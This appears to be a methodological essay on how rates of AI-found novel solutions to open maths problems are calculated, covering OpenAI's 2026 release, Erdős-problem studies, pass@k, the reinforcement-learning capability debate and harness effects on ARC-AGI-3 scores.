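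The reply does not show that AI can do everything human researchers do. Some people also invent the concepts that others combine, and a system that could only recombine would depend on those people for new concepts. OMEGA's near-zero transformative scores fit this concern, but they come from one small model after narrow training. The unit distance proof also leaves open whether AI can invent concepts, because its tools came from human mathematicians.

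Recombinations also differ greatly in difficulty. The unit distance conjecture was famous, and experts had failed to find the combination that disproved it. Many of the other Erdős problems are obscure, and a solution to one often goes unnoticed. A combination that solves such a problem may be new only because nobody had tried very hard to find it.

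## Calculating the rate of novel solutions

Even when experts agree on which solutions are new, a rate depends on what its author counts as a success and what they divide by, so rates for the same run can differ by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's October 2026 release is a good example because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased internal model on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups of results and said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%.

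That is not the share of problems the model solved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) explains that the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% and solutions of special cases at another 27%. They also report that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean. Each way of counting gives a different rate:

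| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | 722 | 18.1% |
| A group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A group of results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 18.1% rate is misleading because several papers may deal with one problem. The 5.9% rate measures how often the model settles a problem, and the 9.3% rate measures how often it contributes something substantial. The published percentages only narrow the number of full solutions that also have a complete Lean proof to between 19 and 156, or 0.5% to 3.9% of the problems.

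The denominator is uncertain too. If "about 4,000" means anything from 3,800 to 4,200, the 9.3% could be anywhere from 8.9% to 9.8%.

Dividing the number of groups by the number of problems also mixes two units. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science, with 73 papers in total. One group covers both the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and the Hellinger conjecture. If OpenAI posed these as two problems, counting the group as one success makes the rate slightly too low.

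### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a line Fortnow quotes, and keeps a public log of corrections there. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first entry. OpenAI withdrew the three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

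These corrections barely affect the rate. If the three withdrawn papers belonged to three separate groups, removing them leaves 369 groups and lowers the rate from 9.3% to 9.2%. If a tenth of the roughly 216 groups without a complete Lean proof turned out to be wrong, the rate would be about 8.8%. Counting or excluding partial results changes the rate much more.

A Lean proof rules out mistakes such as the sign error, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the whole set. The check is sometimes easy. For example, the Lean statement of the model's result on the Riemann zeta function, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

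Novelty is harder to confirm. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers can have incomplete citations, and they invite other mathematicians to help improve them. A missing citation makes it harder to see what the model added, though it doesn't mean the result is old. The figure of 5.9% is best read as an upper limit on the rate of new full solutions in this release, because any earlier solutions that turn up will lower it.

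### The earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45% is for a different set of problems, whose make-up they do not describe, so the lower rate is not evidence that the model got worse.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of problems can matter. Suppose that a share $e$ of the pool is fairly easy, and that a model solves a share $q_e$ of the easy problems and $q_h$ of the hard ones. Its overall rate is

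$$
R = e\,q_e+(1-e)\,q_h
$$

If the model solves 50% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones, it scores 45.5% on a pool where 90% of the problems are easy and 9.5% on a pool where 10% are easy. These figures are invented, but they come close to both of OpenAI's rates without any change in the model's ability.

Computing power may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, whereas Leech and colleagues mention earlier work with swarms of 10,000 agents. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to run the same model with the same computing budget on both pools.

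### From 700 Erdős problems to four new solutions

The Aletheia study is unusually informative because Feng and colleagues reported how many answers survived each check:

| Stage | Problems left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed to Aletheia | 700 | | 100% |
| Passed by its verifier | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Given a definite verdict by human graders | 200 | 94% | 29% |
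| Technically correct | 63 | 32% | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 31% | 0.6% |

A press release could have accurately reported a rate of 30%, 9%, 1.9% or 0.6%, depending on what it counted. The highest rate is about 50 times the lowest. Apart from the step where graders failed to reach a verdict on 12 answers, every stage removed at least two-thirds of the remaining answers, so skipping any one of those stages would have at least tripled the final rate.

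The table also shows how much grading each new solution required. Graders reached a verdict on 200 answers and found four new solutions, or one per 50 answers. This rate may matter more than the 0.6% to a mathematics department deciding whether to run such a system.

Nobody graded the answers that the verifier rejected, so the count excludes any correct ones. A better verifier could raise the rate of new solutions even if Aletheia's ability to find proofs stayed the same.

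Problems wrongly marked as open affect the numerator far more than the denominator, because a few of them can make up most of a system's apparent successes. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bloom's database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten of these, or about 1.5%. But 9 of the 13 problems that Aletheia addressed already had published solutions. If, for example, 15 of the 700 problems had published solutions, Aletheia addressed 60% of those and 0.6% of the rest.

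### Formal proof search on two sets of problems

In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported on an AI system that searches for proofs in Lean, so people do not need to grade each argument. According to a follow-up study, *OEIS Open* (2026), the system keeps a shared collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps left blank. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a sketch and revise it using Lean's error messages. They can pass a blank step to AlphaProof, a program that specialises in searching for Lean proof steps. The search ends when a sketch has no blanks left and passes a final check.

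Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Combining the two sets gives 53 of 845 (6.3%), which doesn't represent the rate for either set.

The 2.5% rate on Erdős problems is about four times Aletheia's 0.6%, but the studies used different sets of problems. A formal search can only include problems that someone has stated in Lean, and these may differ in difficulty from the rest of the database. Other people also solved some of the easier Erdős problems between the two studies. It's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the method without running both systems on the same problems.

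*OEIS Open* tested simpler agents, which could spend up to \$50 per conjecture on the full set and \$200 on a smaller one. An agent that reached the limit might have solved the conjecture with a larger budget, so the result is a rate of solutions within that budget.

### Matching a record and beating it

Some systems look for better examples instead of complete proofs. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said the system had matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. Only the 20% can count as new to the world, because the 75% are rediscoveries or, at best, new ways to reach a known result.

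Even the 20% cannot be compared with a rate of solved conjectures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve is mainly meant to construct objects with good quantitative properties, such as a better constant in an inequality. A tiny improvement in such a constant is a new record, but it usually leaves the best possible value unknown. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since later systems also prove general statements. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

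### Cost per problem and cost per solution

A low cost per problem can hide a high cost per solution. If an average attempt costs $c$ and a share $R$ of attempts succeeds, each success costs

$$
\frac{c}{R}
$$

once failed attempts are included. Tsoukalas and colleagues put their cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If they spent \$300 on each of the 353 problems, the total was about \$106,000, or nearly \$12,000 for each of the nine they resolved.

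The same calculation applies to OpenAI's three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which is an average over successful results. If the model spent as long on each failure, the whole run took about 32 hours per group of results, or 51 hours per full solution. The true figures could be higher, because a failed search may well take longer than a successful one.

### How much chance affects the rate

A rate from a small test can be far from the rate the system would achieve on many similar problems. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that allows for this. The Wilson interval works well for small tests and for rates near zero. For $x$ successes on $n$ problems, with $\hat p=x/n$ and $z=1.96$, it is

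$$
\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}
$$

GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems in the October round of First Proof. With these numbers, the top of the fraction is 0.892 ± 0.343 and the bottom is 1.384, so the interval runs from 40% to 89%. The table applies the same formula to the other results:

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
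|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on First Proof, 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| Formal proof search on Erdős problems, 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.3–4.8% |
| Formal proof search on OEIS conjectures, 44 of 492 | 8.9% | 6.7–11.8% |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems, 4 of 700 | 0.6% | 0.2–1.5% |
| OpenAI's October release, 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | 8.4–10.2% |

The upper end of the interval for 9 of 353 is more than three times its lower end, though the two are only a few percentage points apart. If a later system resolved 14 of the same 353 problems, its rate of 4.0% would still fall inside this interval. The small number of successes limits precision here, regardless of how many problems the system failed to solve.

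The intervals for the two formal searches don't overlap, so the higher rate on OEIS conjectures is unlikely to be due to chance. Those conjectures were probably easier for the system.

A model that solves no problems in a test may still have a success rate above zero. Four of the five models in Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems solved none, and the 95% confidence interval for 0 of 68 extends to 5.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 2.9%, which is within that interval, so its result is weak evidence that it was better than the others at this task.

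The formula assumes that success on one problem is independent of success on the others. That is doubtful for OpenAI's release, where one sign error invalidated three papers. Leech and colleagues also note that the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results from the release. When results tend to be right or wrong together, the interval is too narrow. It also doesn't account for grading mistakes or biased choices of problems, which may matter more than chance.

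### Failures that nobody reports

A success rate can't be calculated without the number of failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results" on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, all ten came with Lean proofs, so their correctness is not in question. But dividing ten solutions by ten published problems doesn't give a meaningful success rate, because OpenAI selected the problems after seeing the results.

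Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said each result cost less than \$2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a blog that had heard that the team tried "something like 500 problems". That would make the success rate about 2%. If every attempt had cost \$2,000, the cost per solution would have been about \$100,000. Nobody has confirmed the 500, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of attempts could matter.

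A developer who can choose which set of problems to report can inflate a model's success rate, even while reporting every failure in that set. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5%, and its developer tries it on 20 separate sets of 20 problems. The model has about a 79% chance of solving at least three problems in at least one set. By publishing only that set, the developer could report a rate of 15% or more.

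Surveys of published results have the same weakness, since researchers rarely write papers about problems that an AI system failed to solve. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open-problem claims in AI-assisted papers, therefore treats its data as evidence about the kinds of problems involved and not as a definitive count of solved ones. *From Solvers to Research* similarly describes the public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems as a register of many different activities. Such records show what AI has achieved, but a growing list may reflect better models or more people trying them.

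### Problems of unequal importance

An ordinary success rate gives a famous conjecture the same weight as an obscure one. A weighted rate avoids this:

$$
R_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}
$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of problem $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the system solved it and 0 if not. Consider a pool of 90 minor problems with a weight of 1 and 10 major ones with a weight of 10. A system that solves nine minor problems has an ordinary rate of 9% and a weighted rate of 4.7%. One that solves five minor and four major problems also has an ordinary rate of 9%, but its weighted rate is 23.7%.

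The weights are a matter of judgment, and people who know the results can choose weights that favour a particular outcome. Epoch AI reduces this risk by assigning each problem to one of four tiers of significance before anyone solves it. When several tiers seem plausible, it picks a lower one to avoid having to downgrade the problem later.

For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 problems from an AI-generated ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate of 9.3%. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model succeeded on about 8% of the others. This is surprising if more important problems tend to be harder. Perhaps well-known problems have a large literature to draw on, but the ranking may also be unreliable. Either way, the release can't be dismissed as a collection of easy, neglected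 problems.

### Using up the easy problems

When a model solves open problems, it changes the pool that remains. For example, a model might be able to solve 50% of the 400 easy problems and 5% of the 3,600 hard ones on a list of 4,000. On its first pass, it would solve 200 easy and 180 hard problems, a rate of 9.5%. The solved problems would then leave the list.

If the model has the same chances on a second pass, it solves 100 of the remaining 200 easy problems and 171 of the 3,420 hard ones. The rate falls to 7.5%, and would fall to about 6.3% on a third pass. It falls because a larger share of the remaining problems is hard, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. In practice the fall could be steeper, because a model that has failed to solve a problem once is likely to fail again.

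A live list of open problems can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A newer model might solve 7.5% of the remaining problems and seem worse than an older one that solved 9.5% of the original list. Bloom's database is still growing, and new problems can have the opposite effect if they are easier than the old ones.

Researchers can avoid most of this by running the old and new models on the same fixed list of problems before either model's solutions become public. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is close to a fixed list, but it retires solved problems.

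### What a report of a rate should disclose

OpenAI disclosed more in its October release than in its August one. Besides the correction log, it published statistics on the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing power used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten proofs. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only those ten proofs. They also say that the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing, and an average for the standard procedure should exclude it.

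To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know:

- which problems the system was given, who chose them and whether they did so before seeing any results
- how many full solutions, special cases and improved bounds the system produced, each counted separately
- how many answers survived each check, and how thoroughly anyone searched for earlier solutions
- how many times the system tried each problem, since repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success (the basis of the pass@k measure)
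- what all the attempts cost, including the failures, and how much people helped
- which results depend on one another, and which ones the developer has since corrected or withdrawn.

The full list of problems, with the outcome for each, is the most valuable item. It would let other researchers exclude problems with known solutions, weight the rest by importance as they see fit, and test another system on the same pool. They can't do any of this when a developer publishes only the successful results and a rounded total.

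## How repeated attempts, compute and software change the rate

A model's solution rate on a fixed set of problems depends on how many attempts it gets, how much it can write in each one and what software runs it. Researchers usually report the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds.

### How to calculate pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows $p$, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate more attempts than they need. Out of $n$ attempts at a problem, $c$ are correct. They then work out how often a random group of $k$ of these attempts would include a correct one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and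 $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong attempts, which gives

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over all its problems. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and two are correct. For $k=10$, most of the factors cancel:

$$
1-\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}=1-\frac{90\times 89}{100\times 99}\approx 0.19
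$$

So ten attempts would solve the problem about 19% of the time. The shortcut of putting the observed 2% success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 18.3%, but its estimates are too low on average.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of solving a hard problem. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had a 0.5% chance of solving one of its test problems on each attempt. With 100 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once would be about 39%.

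Two models with the same pass@1 can also have very different scores at larger $k$. A model that solves each problem on 10% of attempts has a pass@10 of 65%. One that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 10%.

The best sampling temperature also changes with $k$. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a set of 100 is more likely to include a success.

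### Who picks the winning attempt

Making many attempts is legitimate when a reliable check can pick out the one that worked. A program can confirm that a grid of numbers is a Hadamard matrix, so one found on the ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, and the failed attempts only add to the cost.

Without such a check, pass@k overstates what a user would get. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. When the team generated 100 attempts per problem and used the unit tests to choose one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so the gain over a single attempt was only about a sixth as large.

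More attempts give an unreliable checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. The best validator in the UQ project accepted about 5.5% of wrong answers. If its mistakes were independent, it would have a 68% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong answers to the same question. The pass rate would then rise with the number of attempts even if the model could not solve the question.

Short answers also allow lucky guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts.

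### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Pass@k is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. This often raises pass@1 considerably. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

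In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Each base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning.

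They also checked whether the base models were guessing. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that an attempt should count only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The objection is reasonable for results on mathematics with short answers, but it doesn't explain the results on programming.

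Another reply is that the training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper, argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that early training exploits known solutions and may narrow the range of solvable problems, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen it.

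### Why the curves meet

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The trained scores are averages over three training runs:

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 36.8 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| 64 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
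| 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 |

The trained model led by 15 points at one attempt, but that lead had disappeared by 256 attempts. The final difference of 0.8 points is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the trained model may not have ended up behind.

Zhou offers an explanation for the loss. During training, the model attempted each problem in groups of eight. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no success, and the training procedure cannot learn from a group of failures which attempt was better. Training on other problems keeps changing the model, which can make the rare solution even rarer. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight base-model attempts had all failed, pass@256 rose to 73.0%, so the loss is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

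A model can also start solving new problems while its average score stays flat or falls. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

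However, 256 failures don't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts, on average, has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. For some of the newly solvable problems, a solution may simply have gone from very unlikely to likely.

### How often training adds something new

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for new solutions in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang split each model's improvement at pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within a length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the base model could solve, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems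 that only the trained models had solved. Only about five of these (3.5%) held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

The length limit explained much of the rest. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better than the base models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% to the base models' 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%. A tight limit can therefore make a model look more capable when it only writes more concisely.

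Gains are larger on some tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. Of the problems that only one version solved, the trained version solved 33 and the earlier version solved one. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might shrink further with more attempts. But the earlier version solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the trained version did with eight.

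Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could inspect every step. A small model first learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, too few to reduce the hard strings one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a".

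The effect also appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before the training, it had rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of known steps. Both tasks were designed to reward shortcuts, though, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary mathematics. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews similar findings and concludes that a task may be learnable even if the base model never completes it, provided the model already has the separate skills.

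Help from a stronger model can also add solutions. In Cai, Fang and colleagues' *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the student's ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised scores at every number of attempts. But the gain doesn't show that the student could have found the new solutions alone.

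The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely and sometimes creates new recombinations. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models because their developers don't release the base versions.

The distinction may also matter less in practice than in theory. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt, the expected number of attempts falls from 10,000 to 100. For a laboratory that can run only a few hundred, the problem goes from almost hopeless to solvable, even though the base model could have solved it in principle.

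### Counting different good answers

Pass@k gives a model the same credit for ten copies of one correct solution as for ten different solutions. That is enough if the aim is to settle a conjecture, but a researcher looking for ideas would want variety. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, therefore sorts a model's answers to a prompt into groups that are essentially equivalent. Its first metric is the number of groups among $k$ answers. Its second also takes quality into account:

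$$
\text{utility}_k=\frac{1-q}{1-q^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}q^{\,i-1}\,d_i\,u_i
$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The user's patience, $q$, is the probability that they ask for another answer. With $q=0.8$ and three answers, each of quality 10, the utility is 10 if all three differ, 6.7 if only the second repeats the first, and 4.1 if all three are the same. A model can't raise this score by producing varied nonsense, because bad answers add little. But the answers only have to differ from one another, so they may all be well known.

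Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, instead measure how unusual a text is by the share of its four-word sequences that do not occur in the Pile, a large collection of training text. They combine each prompt's novelty with the average novelty of all the tested models' answers to it. Their metric, q@Tail, is a model's average quality on the most unusual prompts, such as the top 25%.

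q@Tail seems to capture part of what people value in creative writing. Wang and colleagues divided a creative-writing benchmark into fifths by novelty, ranked the models on each fifth, and compared those rankings with one based on human preferences. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.39 and 0.33 for the two most novel fifths and between 0.06 and 0.15 for the other three. But the human ranking closely follows overall model quality, so q@Tail may partly measure general ability.

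The metric also shows why novelty and quality need to be measured together. Doubling the temperature made answers 36.5% more novel by this measure but lowered q@Tail by 55.3%. Min-p sampling, which rules out very unlikely tokens, raised q@Tail by 17.7% but made answers 16.3% less novel. Most of the other methods the team tried for promoting creativity also increased novelty but lowered quality.

Q@Tail's measure of novelty is too superficial for judging scientific discoveries. It would count an old theorem in unusual words as novel, but not a new idea in common phrases. Q@Tail also doesn't count how many different good answers a model can give, so it complements NoveltyBench but can't replace it.

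### How software changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model, or harness, can change a score as much as a new model does. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, which score a system by how few actions it needs compared with people. The standard harness keeps only the model's notes, while a second one also preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra can reason at several levels of effort:

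| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Harness that preserves reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | \$48,090 | 98.4% | \$19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | \$40,705 | 99.9% | \$18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | \$37,317 | 98.4% | \$18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | \$26,098 | 98.6% | \$17,332 |

At high effort, preserving the reasoning added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. The benefit of extra reasoning also seemed to depend on the harness. From medium to maximum effort, the score rose by 24 points with the standard harness but hardly changed with the one that preserved the reasoning. More effort reduced the total cost with both harnesses, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

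OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

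Outside developers report higher scores on the 25 public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO, an agent system running Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels and scored 100%. AVO has persistent memory, tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for a harness that keeps a log of past moves outside the model and retrieves only the relevant parts.

NVIDIA describes AVO's result as an improvement from a 30% baseline. That baseline appears to be the 30.2% verified score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which was measured on different games. The private games are harder than the public ones, and developers can tune their systems to the public set, as *ARC-AGI-3* notes. The 70-point difference therefore probably overstates what AVO added.

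An elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another writes and tests a simulation of the game. OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games for \$1,040. Another system that represents a game's dynamics as Python code scored 19.8% for \$115.

### Testing the model or the whole system

The case for a simple, shared harness is that it makes models easier to compare and exposes their weaknesses. If each developer supplies its own software, a higher score may come from a better model, better memory or a strategy an engineer wrote in advance. Such a strategy would be a particular problem in a test of learning, because it would leave the system less to work out for itself.

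OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its products use. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they rarely face in practice. Using the same harness for every model can also be unfair, since deleting stored reasoning hurts a model that depends heavily on it more than one that writes good notes.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. Astra's 54.8% measures how well the model learns a game when it has to save what matters in its own notes. Its 99.9% measures the model together with its developer's memory system, on games that were not public. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, because preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it hints about the games. AVO's 100% measures a model, a memory system and a supervisor together, on games that its developers could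 inspect. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results for both of its harnesses.

To measure a harness's contribution, testers need to run the same model with and without it on the same private problems, ideally repeating this with several models. The October round of First Proof didn't isolate the effect of ProofCouncil's software, because ProofCouncil used several models besides GPT-6 Astra. Testers should also report the cost, since ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems.

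## What these rates show about general capability

Many people take a high novel-solution rate as evidence of general capability. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system found correct solutions that were new to the world.
2. The abilities that produced them also work in other fields.
3. The same abilities extend to other kinds of intellectual work, such as choosing problems and forming concepts.
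4. The system can keep producing new solutions.

If all four premises are true, the system has general, open-ended capability. Literature searches and Lean proofs can support the first premise for individual results. A rate alone provides little evidence for the other three.

### The case for the inference

Chollet complained that developers can make a chess program skilled by building in knowledge. This is harder with an open problem. Developers can train a model on every published technique, but nobody knows which techniques will work together, so developers can't give the model that knowledge.

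The leading systems are also general-purpose. AlphaGo could play only Go, whereas GPT-6 Astra has solved research problems in mathematics, done physics calculations and learned unfamiliar games. Its success across these tasks is evidence that its mathematical results don't reflect a narrow skill.

The difficulty of the problems also matters. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares that proof to AlphaGo's move 37 and expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

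A machine doesn't necessarily need general ability to do a task that people find hard, as chess showed. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well because a program can check many proofs, which lets a system make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that extra computing power will keep helping in fields with clear feedback long after it stops helping where results are harder to verify.

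### How the same models do in other fields

Two generations of OpenAI models have results in mathematics, games and machine learning:

| Task | GPT-5.6 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics | Main tool behind a proof in Epoch AI's "solid result" tier | Solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems in Lean |
| Unfamiliar games (official ARC-AGI-3 score) | 7.78% | 62.7% |
| Inventing a training method (InnovationEval) | 15% of the human gain | No fair score, because it probably knew the human method |

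In July 2026, one model of the GPT-5.6 generation helped settle an open problem in mathematics, while another scored below 8% on games that untrained people can learn. Success in open mathematics did not guarantee success elsewhere. But models improved at the games within two months, even allowing for the large effect of the software around a model.

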